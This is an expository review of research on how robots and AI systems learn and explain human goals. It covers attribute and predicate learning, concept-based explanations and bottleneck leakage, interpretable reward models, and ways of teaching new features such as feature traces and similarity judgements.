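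Guan and colleagues tested both methods on a walking robot, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a simulated snake, with nine attributes across the four tasks and 20 target behaviours for each task. The first method succeeded in 80–100% of trials, depending on the task and on how it represented the attributes, and successful trials took 2.5 to 6.4 answers on average. The second succeeded in 55–95% and took 4 to 12 answers. A standard method that learns from comparisons of clips always succeeded with the walking robot and the car, but needed an average of 85 and 162 answers respectively. It succeeded in 60% of trials with the arm and only 5% with the snake. These results support Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that comparing raw behaviour is an inefficient way to convey a wish that people can name.

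The comparison leaves out the work of teaching the attributes. Learning two at once took about 200 labelled clips, and later users benefit only if they want the same attributes. Both methods also did worse near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one failure, the system raised its target for step size but the robot's steps didn't get longer, so the search got stuck. The strength scores were still accurate there, and the fault was mainly in the reward function meant to produce the requested strength.

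### Teaching words and rules in conversation

PRESCA's user has to answer hundreds of questions about one concept, but an instructor in the same room as a robot can point at an object and name it. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot arm that sorts foam blocks and starts with none of the nouns, adjectives, prepositions or verbs it will need. When the instructor uses an unknown word, the robot asks about it.

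The robot learns an adjective like "red" in two steps. It links the word to an internal symbol, such as R43, and links the symbol to a region of colour space using examples the instructor points out. The word has no built-in meaning, so an instructor could teach the robot to use "red" for a shape. The robot represents prepositions as combinations of simple spatial relations, such as the alignment of two objects, and verbs as sequences of simple actions. If it doesn't know "orange" or "in" while learning the verb "store", it can ask about those words first and then return to the verb.

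With this approach, the robot can easily detect a missing concept, because it receives a word that has no entry in its memory. A robot that senses only a push on its arm has no such signal. But this approach can only teach words that fit the properties the robot already measures. The robot describes an object by its colour, size and shape, so if a fragile block and a sturdy one match on all three, no number of examples will teach it "fragile".

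Knowing the names of objects is also not enough to follow a rule about them. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints*, studied an agent that builds toy trucks in a simulator and initially has no concepts of the trucks or their parts. If the teacher replaces a yellow part with a red one, the agent can't tell whether yellow is forbidden, red is required or the rule applies only to dump trucks. A sentence such as "All fenders of fire trucks are red" settles the question. The agent translates it into logic, and the planner rejects any fire truck that breaks the rule:

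violated ← fireTruck(X), fender(Y), have(X, Y), not red(Y)

Park and colleagues compared four ways of teaching the agent, using 30 sets of 40 building tasks with 22 types of part and six types of truck. The agent made the most errors when it shared no part names with the teacher, and far fewer when it did. Remembering individual corrections ("use this instead of this") did not reliably reduce errors further. General rules did, even though the agent was no better at recognising parts, so the benefit came from planning. The simulator supplied exact object positions and the teacher followed a fixed script, so the study doesn't show how well the agent would cope with a real workshop or loosely worded rules.

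### Predicates from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can judge many everyday predicates without training on examples from the user. In *TANDEM* (2026), such a model invents a predicate by giving it a name and a plain-language definition. IsOpen(x), for instance, means "x is open". To check it for a particular box, the system asks the model whether the definition is true of that box in the camera image. In principle, the coffee owner could define electronics(x) the same way, with one sentence instead of 300 labels.

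*InterPreT* (2024) comes closest to letting users state goals that the system has no term for. The user states a goal such as "put plate on table mat", GPT-4 writes a Python function to test whether the goal has been met, and the user's comments help refine the function. The robot learns the preconditions of its actions in the same way.

More recent systems mostly invent predicates to help the robot plan. Athalye and colleagues gave a vision-language model six human demonstrations of cleaning a table and ten of making juice. The model proposed many predicates, often more than 100, and a search procedure then kept a small set that made planning efficient and reproduced the demonstrations. Without this selection, the method failed completely in simulation. For cleaning, the selected predicates included OnFloor and IsEraser.

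The researchers then tested whether a real Spot robot could find a correct plan in new situations. It succeeded in all 15 cleaning trials and 10 of the 15 juice trials. A vision-language model that planned directly from images and demonstrations succeeded in 11 cleaning trials and 5 juice trials. One new task was to wipe the table and then put the eraser away, a combination that no demonstration contained. But the goal had to use predicates that people had supplied at the start, such as WipedOffTable and InsideContainer. *ExoPredicator* (2025) also starts from a given goal predicate. These systems can learn that an eraser matters for wiping a table, but they don't learn a new term for what the user wants.

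Every failure on the real robot occurred because the model misjudged a predicate. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) reduced such errors by training a classifier for each predicate. A language model guesses which actions make a predicate true or false, and the classifier learns to change its output when one of those actions occurs and keep it constant otherwise. Like PRESCA's seeds, the classifier's training examples come from changes between states, but nobody has to label them. The language model uses high training error as a sign that its guess was probably wrong.

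With 20 demonstrations for each of two real tasks, this method found a correct plan from images in 92% of unfamiliar table-cleaning tasks and 98% of unfamiliar object-retrieval tasks. Athalye and colleagues' method, given the correct predicates in advance, succeeded in 33% and 18%. Its success rates rose to 73% and 87% when the researchers also gave it some of the correct truth values, so most of the difference came from recognising predicates in images. On the physical robot, where a first-attempt success scored 1 and later successes scored less, Wang and colleagues' method averaged 0.78 and 0.87. A person choosing the next action with the same cameras and motor skills scored 0.87 and 0.95.

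A predicate can be useful for planning without meaning anything to the user. In three simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the names of actions and known predicates from the language model's prompt. Learning took about three times as long, but success on new tasks barely fell, from 92.3% to 91.9%. Their system labelled one learned predicate P_toy_table_0. A user could guess from the label that it relates toys to the table, but not exactly when it is true. *InfoCon* (Liu, Luo and Yang, 2024) goes further, dividing demonstrations into stages such as grasping or aligning an object without using any human names. Robots trained with these stages did about as well as robots trained with human labels. These results fit Kambhampati and colleagues' warning that a system's own abstractions may not give people a language for stating goals.

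*STRIPS-WM* (2026) takes the goal as an image, which its classifier converts into the system's own predicates, so the user doesn't need to name anything. That would suit an owner who wants the cup on a particular table. But an image of the finished scene can't show that the cup should be kept away from the laptop on the way, or which details of the scene don't matter.

Even a small error rate can make a plan fail. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), the model for one robot arm had six predicates and 11 possible ground atoms. If each atom were independently right 97% of the time, all 11 would be right only 72% of the time. In practice, two related predicates, gripper_empty and holding, caused every planning failure. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* asks each question in five wordings and takes the majority answer. This helps with random errors, but if the model's use of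 "near" differs from the user's, all five answers may be wrong in the same way.

For everyday visual concepts, vision-language models have largely overtaken PRESCA's method of collecting hundreds of labels, although no experiment compares the two directly. The results above probably understate the advantage, since Athalye and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, all much weaker than the models of late 2026. Labels from the user remain valuable for personal concepts, such as which mugs are too precious to use, because the model has no way to determine the boundary. A true-or-false predicate still can't replace Guan and colleagues' adjustable attributes for preferences of degree.

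Some goals also depend on what happened earlier. *PDDL-ART* (2026) gives the example of an oil change, where the engine cap is fastened at both the start and the end. A planner whose only goal is IsFastened(cap) could finish without doing anything. The goal also needs a predicate such as IsOpenedOnce(cap), which no single image can verify. For preferences about visiting a place, Soni and colleagues proposed a flag that becomes true on the first visit and stays true. A similar flag could record that the cap has been opened.

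## How can the system show, in the user's terms, what it takes the goal to be?

A user who has demonstrated a goal, or taught the system a new word for it, still doesn't know how the system understood the goal. The robot that mistook its owner's detours for a preference for long paths revealed the error only when it moved to another room. If it had reported "you prefer longer paths" after the first demonstration, the owner could have objected at once.

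People mostly ask for an explanation when something surprises them. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, give the example of a household robot that puts a birthday cake out on the patio. An owner who asks why probably knows that the cake has to stay cool, and wants to know why it isn't in the fridge. If the owner didn't realise that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cold today, they learn something and the robot needs no correction. But an owner who knows both facts may still think that a patio is the wrong place for a cake, and then the robot's rule has to change. An explanation is useful for correcting a goal only if it shows, in words the owner understands, which belief the owner and the robot don't share.

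### Two designs for explaining in concepts

One way to explain a neural network in human concepts is to train it as usual and then test it for a concept. In TCAV, the best-known method of this kind, a user supplies examples with and without the concept, such as images of a cup near electronics and images of a cup elsewhere. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups using the network's internal activations, which yields a direction in activation space that represents the concept. The method then measures how the network's output changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.

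The last step matters because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. Suppose a network computes two activations for each path, h₁ for length and h₂ for nearness to the laptop, and scores the path as −h₁. A classifier could read nearness perfectly from h₂, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the score. An owner who was told only that the concept is detectable would be wrongly reassured. Measuring the effect on the output can mislead too. If the example paths near the laptop also tend to be short, the classifier's direction may mix the two activations, for instance 0.8 of h₂ and −0.6 of h₁. Moving one unit in that direction lowers h₁ by 0.6 and so raises the score by 0.6, which would wrongly suggest that the network rewards nearness.

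The other design is the concept bottleneck. The first part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part computes the answer from them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines the design by the requirement that the output depend on the input only through the predicted concepts. A user can read the list, correct an entry and see whether the answer changes.

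The predicted concepts often carry extra information, which is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates it with a task where the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. In the coffee example, a path might be bad if it passes near the laptop or near a person. The network gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, and the user reads anything below 0.5 as "no". The laptop's number could be 0.1 when the path is near neither, and 0.4 when it is near only a person. The user reads "not near the laptop" both times, but the second part of the network can use the difference to detect whether a person is close. So the verdict may stay the same even if the user corrects the entry for the person.

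*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts, as when the laptop's number carries information about the person, from task leakage, which occurs when:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's number for it, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. If the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, knowing whether a path is near the laptop gives 0.31 bits about whether the path is bad. The leaky number gives 0.81 bits, the maximum possible.

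One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part of the network. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc fix, and a strict bottleneck can be much less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. If the only concepts are path length and cup tilt, a robot with a strict bottleneck can't learn to avoid the laptop. A leaky bottleneck lets it learn this by encoding information about the laptop in the tilt value, but the owner would then be told that the robot rejected a path because of the tilt. Defenders of leakage have a point when accuracy is what matters, but an owner who wants to check the goal is better off with the strict version, because the robot's behaviour will show that it ignores the laptop.

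### Answering "why not my plan?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) applies the first design to planning. The planner can use any internal model, including a neural network, as long as the system can try out actions in it. The user lists concepts that seem relevant, and the system trains a classifier for each one from positive and negative examples. The user can then propose a different plan and ask why the system didn't choose it.

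In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the system's plan is to jump over a skull and fetch a key. Suppose the user asks why the player doesn't walk left instead. The simulator shows that walking left fails, but it represents the state as 256 bytes of game memory, which contain no explanation the user could read. The system therefore searches for a missing precondition among the user's concepts, starting with all those that are false in the state where the action failed. It then tries the same action in many nearby states, which it reaches by random walks. Whenever the action works, the system eliminates every candidate that was false at the time, because the action succeeded without it.

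For example, suppose move-left fails when the player has no key, is not on a ladder and has a skull to the left. The candidates for the unmet precondition are "has the key", "on a ladder" and "no skull on the left". One successful step to the left on an open platform, without the key, rules out the first two. The system then reports that move-left failed because skull-not-on-left was false.

If the user's plan would work but has a higher cost, the system looks for a lower bound on the cost of each step, using the lowest cost it can find for performing the action while certain concepts are true. In a modified version of the game where the player can attack the skull, the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left has a cost of at least 500. The search uses as few concepts as it can while still showing that the user's plan is worse. This kind of answer reveals more about the goal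 than a precondition does, because a precondition describes how the world works, while costs are part of what the system tries to minimise. A user who thinks an attack should have a low cost has therefore found a disagreement about the objective.

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, argue that every concept used to explain an agent's move should relate to the goal. In chess, they would accept "king safety" but not "knight in A4". Their system matches each move to a sentence built from expert templates. In Connect 4, for example, it might advise playing column 4 because that provides centre dominance and creates a three-in-a-row. During training, the same matching model determines when the agent earns an intermediate reward, so the explanations mention things the agent was rewarded for. Agents learned about as fast as with rewards designed by experts, and people who saw the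 explanations performed better at the task. But the system picks the sentence that best fits the move, so an agent that made the move for some other reason would get the same explanation.

#### How far to trust the answer

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations in the user's own concepts can easily feed the user's existing beliefs. Their safeguard is to attach a probability to each answer. Suppose a concept is true in a fraction f of all states, and the system initially gives it a probability p of being a precondition. If the action then succeeds in a state where the concept is true, the probability becomes:

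p / (p + f · (1 − p))

Starting from p = 0.5, one success raises the probability to 91% for a rare concept (f = 0.1), but only to 53% for a common one (f = 0.9). Ten successes raise the common one only to 74%, because a common concept would probably have been true anyway. In the experiments, the lowest probability for a correct answer was 51%, for a very common concept. The system still chose it because about 100 samples had eliminated all the other concepts.

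A single missed detection by a classifier would rule out the right concept, and this happened with some of the less accurate classifiers for Montezuma's Revenge. In the final version, a contrary observation only lowers a concept's probability, and the system drops the concept when its probability falls below 1%.

The system reports that the user's vocabulary is insufficient if no candidate survives or if no combination of the concepts can account for the higher cost. A robot whose only concepts were "long path" and "tilted cup" could not explain why a short, level path past the laptop is bad, because other short, level paths are fine. The report can be wrong, because bad classifiers can also eliminate every candidate. The system can also miss a real gap if an irrelevant concept survives because it happens to be true in every successful sample.

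When the user's list of concepts lacks one the system needs to explain why an action fails, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that the system show the user a state where the action fails and one where it succeeds, and ask what differs. This may help if the user knows the missing concept but forgot to list it. If the user has never had the concept, the system would have to teach it, and Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method for that.

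#### Whether the explanations helped

The user studies involved 100 students. In the first, 40 people compared the system's explanation with a shorter one that gave only the failed action or the cost of each step. The explanation in concepts was more useful to 19 of 20 people in the precondition cases and 16 of 20 in the cost cases. On average, they rated its completeness only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively.

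In the second study, participants played a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. When they broke a rule, the game restarted and showed them an explanation. The 23 people who saw a sentence stating the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen an AI player would attend to. They also needed fewer steps (36 against 53). The comparison favours concepts because the sentence states the rule, while the map only points to the switch. Both studies measured how well people understood the task, and in neither did anyone use an explanation to change what the system was trying to do.

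### A robot that names what it is unsure about

Sreedharan and colleagues' method requires the user to ask the question. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot start the exchange, using a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). The robot looks for features that the demonstrator may have neglected. Someone who is careful to keep a cup upright will hold it at nearly the same tilt every time, but a distance they aren't controlling will vary widely.

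What counts as wide depends on the feature. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators who cared about every possible subset of the features. This gave them two distributions for each feature, one of the variance to expect when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when the demonstrator doesn't. The robot then computes a probability for each possible set N of neglected features:

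P(N | σ₁², …, σ_k²) ∝ P(N) · ∏ᵢ P(σᵢ² | oᵢ)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of feature i across the demonstrations, and oᵢ is 0 if the feature is in N and 1 if it isn't. Suppose the observed variance in tilt is eight times as likely if the owner attended to tilt, and the observed variance in distance to the laptop is six times as likely if the owner neglected that distance. If all four possible sets are equally likely beforehand, the set containing only the laptop distance has a probability of 76% afterward. The next most likely explanation, that the owner neglected nothing, has a probability of 13%.

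A feature that doesn't matter, such as distance to an apple, also varies widely. To avoid pointless questions, a language model (GPT-5.2) first predicts which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. The robot inserts the most probable set into a fixed sentence: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." It then asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind, and learns from them on the assumption that the person attended to the laptop in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones.

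In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations in which the demonstrator ignored one or two of four relevant features, then received up to five more. When the demonstrator had ignored one feature, ASQ recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features, whichever feature it was. When the demonstrator had ignored two, the size of the advantage depended on which two. If the ignored feature was height above the table, the learned reward was good from the start, because demonstrators who attended to the other three features happened to keep the cup at a sensible height.

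Twelve people then taught a real Franka robot arm. They knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Before giving three more demonstrations for each task, they either received no guidance, watched the robot perform what it had learned, or heard the sentence naming the neglected feature. The table shows the average change in the true reward of the robot's preferred trajectories, as a fraction of the range from worst to best, and the workload measured by a standard questionnaire.

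| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Hearing the sentence | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The difference in reward is statistically significant but small, and it depends on how the robot weights the demonstrations. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, those that followed the sentence also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it assumed in all three conditions that people had attended to the neglected feature, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the robot's assumption about what the person was attending to. The sentence seems to justify that assumption, since people who heard it overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, while those who watched the robot often misidentified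 the problem. Differences in workload were not significant. The sentence always named the right feature in this study, so the study did not test the variance method on real people's demonstrations.

ASQ also assumes that its list of features is complete, so it would not help the robot that knows only about path length. In the original room, every demonstration is a detour of length 14, so the variance is zero. The owner seems to have controlled length carefully, and the robot would ask nothing. ASQ's sentence also names an uncertain feature without showing what weight the robot currently gives to any feature.

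### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

A person who found it hard to control the distance to the laptop may find it just as hard in a second demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues), the robot instead shows two motions and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of motions it expects to learn the most from, usually one that differs in a neglected feature. It names that feature and asks the person to focus on it.

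In simulation, this starting point beat the standard one, which relies on the demonstrations for every feature, by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. If the robot wrongly classes a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards good information and must relearn it.

Twelve new participants answered ten questions per task, with and without the corrected starting point and with and without the sentence. The starting point and the sentence each improved the learned reward significantly, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, though participants did not feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. They reported far less physical demand than the people who had guided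 the arm by hand in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant. As before, the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected.

In simulations with a single neglected feature, directing attention to that feature improved the learned reward for the first few questions, but the reward then got worse. People who consider only the laptop don't show how much extra path length or tilt they would accept to avoid it. One participant similarly complained of being unsure how much to prioritise the feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not tested when to do so.

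### Rewards built from named concepts

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is normally a large network with no readable parts. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, replace it with a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

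For a prompt x and an answer y, c contains scores for ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. The weights w depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. Suppose correctness has a weight of 2 and readability has a weight of 0.5, and answer A scores 1 higher than answer B on readability but 0.5 lower on correctness. A's reward is then 0.5 lower than B's, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 38% of the time. A user can see how each concept affected the result and dispute the weights.

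Labelling every answer for every concept is expensive, so the system chooses which label would be most informative. Its concept scores became accurate faster than with random labelling, and it predicted people's preferences about equally well. Laguna and colleagues did not test whether anyone could use the concepts to correct the reward. The labels came from GPT-4o, so the "readability" score reflects how GPT-4o rates readability. Leakage is also possible, because the scores are continuous and the system learns them together with the preferences. One of the ten concepts is helpfulness, which is close to what the reward is supposed to measure, so a large weight on it explains little.

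Another way to make the reward readable is to express it as a tree of simple tests, as Kalra and Brown do in *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*. They report preliminary evidence that the tree helps in judging how well a reward matches human intent.

### Putting preference data into words

Developers can also look for the goal in the data before a reward model learns from it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles, which people can inspect for signs of annotator bias. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each text with a few active features from a large learned set. It then finds which features predict people's choices and describes them in words. An earlier workshop version, *Learning interpretable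 descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts, such as giving a multi-paragraph response with headers, accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

Such a description can have the same fault as the robot's belief about long paths. Annotators may choose answers with headers because those answers are better organised, and a model that learned to reward headers would add them to badly organised text. The description reveals this risk, but the comparisons alone may not be enough to tell whether people wanted headers or better organisation.

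The descriptions have led to at least one correction. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples, which improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. The data had recorded what the voters chose, so this change didn't repair a misunderstanding. The researchers overruled the voters because they had a different aim.

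*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether people can correct an inferred goal themselves. A language model gives reasons for choosing each option in a set of example choices, then groups the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. For each dimension, the system finds a direction in the 4,096 numbers that another model uses to represent an option. It can then learn how much weight a person gives each dimension.

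In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, with 20 choices each. Using the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Two groups in each experiment also saw, after every choice, three statements about what it seemed to reveal. One group could keep or remove each statement, and the other could move it along a five-point scale from "skip" to "love" (in the film version). The system combined choices and edits by minimising:

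−log P(choices | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ is the list of weights, θ̄ is the list suggested by the edits, λ discourages large weights, and μ sets how strongly the edits count. With μ = 0, the system ignores the edits. The table compares the results with those from the same person's choices alone. Positive preference scores mean people favoured the summary that used their edits.

| What people could do | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for summary, dilemmas | Preference for summary, films |
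|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Move statements along a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

People can therefore improve a system's model of what they want by editing it in words, and the edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. But the language model chose the words, so people could not add a dimension it had missed. The method also captured much less of the variation among chatbot answers (6%) than among dilemmas or films (about 15%), and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test edits of chatbot preferences with people.

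The film group that could only keep or remove statements liked the resulting summaries much better, even though the edits did not improve accuracy. A summary based on people's edits partly repeats what they have just told the system, which may be why they approve of it. In the dilemma experiment, the summaries that people judged used μ = 2, while the most accurate predictions nearly always came from values between 0.01 and 1. A user's approval of a stated goal is therefore weak evidence that the system has understood it, and predicting the user's later choices is a better test.

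## How can a robot learn which features of a task matter to a person?

A robot can ask about a feature it has neglected, or let its owner change that feature's weight, only if the feature is already on its list. Otherwise, it has to learn the feature first, ideally without much work for the owner. Researchers initially designed special kinds of demonstrations and judgements to teach robots new features, and more recent systems use language.

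### What the robot should aim for

In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues express the aim as a score. The robot should have the representation φ_R that maximises:

−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

φ_R and φ_H are again the robot's and the person's representations, written as lists of numbers. F is a matrix of weights that turns the robot's list into an estimate of the person's. The sum is the total squared error of this estimate over all possible sequences of states, and min_F selects the F that makes this total smallest. The last term adds a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's list.

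Suppose the owner thinks about the cup's height above the table, while the robot records the heights of the cup and the table above the floor. The best F subtracts the table's height from the cup's. This estimate is always right, so the concept is linearly recoverable. If the owner's reward is a weighted sum w · φ_H and φ_H = Fᵀφ_R, the robot can express the same reward in its own features as (Fw) · φ_R. For example, if the owner deducts 5 points for each metre the cup is above the table, the robot can deduct 5 points per metre of cup height and add 5 per metre of table height.

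Distance to the laptop fails this test if the robot records only how far the cup is to the right of the laptop, with negative numbers for positions to the left. At positions −1, 0 and 1, the distance the owner cares about is 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying the robot's number by 1 gives the correct distance on the right but the wrong sign on the left. The best multiplier is 0, which leaves a total squared error of 2 and a score of −2 − λ. A robot that recorded the distance itself would score −λ. The first robot has the necessary information, since dropping the minus sign would give the distance, but a weighted sum can't do that.

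Bobu and colleagues derive the score from four requirements. The error term favours representations that capture everything that matters to the person. The penalty on size discourages irrelevant features, which the robot might otherwise connect with the goal by accident. The restriction to linear maps limits the person's effort, because the robot would need many more labelled examples to learn a more complicated translation. The score has no separate term for the fourth requirement, that people can understand the representation. Bobu and colleagues expect this to follow almost automatically, because a robot that can translate its representation into the person's can show them situations labelled with the translation.

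The score is more useful for comparing methods than for running a robot, because nobody can observe a real person's φ_H and the review offers no practical way to maximise the score. The score also treats all the person's features alike, whereas Haug and colleagues' teaching risk depends on how much the hidden features affect the reward. A robot could therefore lose as many points for misjudging a feature the person barely cares about as for misjudging the distance to the laptop.

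The review's main conclusion is that a more structured representation allows better alignment but always requires more human effort. The table shows where that effort goes for each type of representation.

| Representation | What can go wrong | Where the effort goes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations, such as camera images | The robot learns accidental patterns | Collecting varied demonstrations, possibly thousands per task |
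| A set of named features | A feature is missing or irrelevant | Specifying or teaching each feature |
| A short list of numbers learned by a neural network | The network keeps the wrong information | Designing suitable training tasks or labelling examples |
| A graph of objects and relations | An object or relation is missing | Building and maintaining the graph |

### Feature traces

A neural network can learn a missing feature from more demonstrations of the whole task, but each demonstration combines information about which features matter with information about how to trade them off. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) separates the two with a new kind of input called a feature trace. To teach distance from the laptop, the owner places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature is strongest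 at the start of the trace and should weaken with every step.

A single trace gives the robot many comparisons, because each state should show more of the feature than every later one. A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments with the real robot, contains 741 such pairs. Ten traces of that length give 7,410, plus 90 pairs that label the starting points as equal to one another and the end points as equal to one another. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs, using the Boltzmann formula with the feature's value in place of reward.

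The process starts when the owner pushes the robot's arm and the robot detects, from a low β, that no known feature explains the push. The robot asks for traces, learns the new feature and adds it to the list with a weight of zero. It then uses the original push, which it can now explain, to update the new feature's weight, and plans a new motion.

An expert taught a real robot arm six features, including distance to the table and keeping a cup upright. The learned features mostly resembled the true ones, even in positions far from the traces. The least accurate feature penalised collisions with two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, the method learned a more accurate reward than a neural network trained on demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. The demonstrations averaged 61 states and were longer than the traces, so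 the method's advantage did not come from having more data.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features also beat the demonstration method, even though that method used expert demonstrations from the real robot. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers told participants which features to teach. The study shows that people can teach a feature they have been told about, but it didn't test whether they can identify the feature behind their own objection.

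The researchers also helped the robot ignore irrelevant information. They gave the network only the positions or only the orientations of the robot's parts, depending on the feature, because it picked up accidental correlations when it received both. Noise in the traces is another problem. According to the review by Bobu and colleagues, features taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but noisy features had about as much error as raw observations.

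*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends the method to cases where no correction has occurred. The person teaches every feature separately and then demonstrates the whole task. In both versions, the person must be able to isolate a feature and move the robot through different values of it. That is easy for distance to a laptop, but according to the 2020 paper, people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

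### Similarity judgements

People can often tell that two motions are alike without being able to say why. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, use this ability to learn all the features at once. The robot shows three trajectories and the person picks the two that are most similar. A neural network then learns to describe each trajectory with a few numbers, so that similar trajectories get similar descriptions. For a similar pair A and P and an odd one out N, the training penalty is:

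max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two descriptions and α is a safety margin. If d(A, P) is 4, d(A, N) is 3 and α is 1, the penalty is 2. Training reduces the penalty to zero by making d(A, N) at least 1 greater than d(A, P). The method also applies the penalty with A and P swapped.

The person doesn't say which trajectory is better, so the same representation can work for opposite goals. An owner might want the robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table in case it drops the mug, but to stay well above the table when steam from a meal interferes with its sensors. Height above the table matters in both cases, but its weight differs. Once the robot has the representation, it learns each preference from ordinary comparisons.

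In simulations with four true features, 1,000 similarity judgements produced a better representation than 1,000 preference comparisons did. But on the robot-arm task, with only 100 judgements, the method did no better than a network with random weights. The random network often beat the networks trained on preference comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data, and that learning a wrong bias is worse than having no bias.

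Ten people then gave 100 similarity judgements each about trajectories that differed in height above the table and distance from a laptop. The resulting representation predicted these two features about twice as well as a random network, and helped the robot learn individual preferences. It worked almost as well for people whose judgements were not in the training data. This suggests that many users could share the work of building a representation, though the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

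Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose trajectory A is low and near the laptop, B is low and far from it, and C is high and near it. Someone who thinks mainly about spills may group A with C because both are near the laptop, while someone who worries about dropping the cup may group A with B because both are low. The judgements can therefore depend on a person's priorities, which the method was supposed to leave out. The researchers had also described both features to participants beforehand, so they partly created the representation they were trying to recover.

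### Learning what to look for in images

Both methods worked with positions and orientations that the system already knew. A robot that sees only camera images must also learn which parts of the image matter. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) start with a vision network trained on ordinary photographs and adjust it using people's preferences. Each person ranks three videos, and the method assumes that the second-best is more similar to the best than the worst is. It adjusts the network until the distances between videos match these rankings.

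The reward then measures how closely a video of the robot's behaviour matches a video of good behaviour. The method uses a calculation called optimal transport, which pairs up the frames of the two videos so that the total difference between paired frames, as measured by the adjusted network, is as small as possible. Because the reward comes from this comparison, the person's rankings only have to teach the robot which features matter.

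In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a target together rather than one at a time. After 150 rankings by a simulated person, the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as a robot trained on the true reward. A standard method that learned a reward directly from the same rankings succeeded no more than about 10% of the time, and doubling its data helped only slightly. The standard method's network attended to the robot arm and the background, while the adjusted network attended to the objects and the target. The adjusted network also worked for a different model of robot arm without further training.

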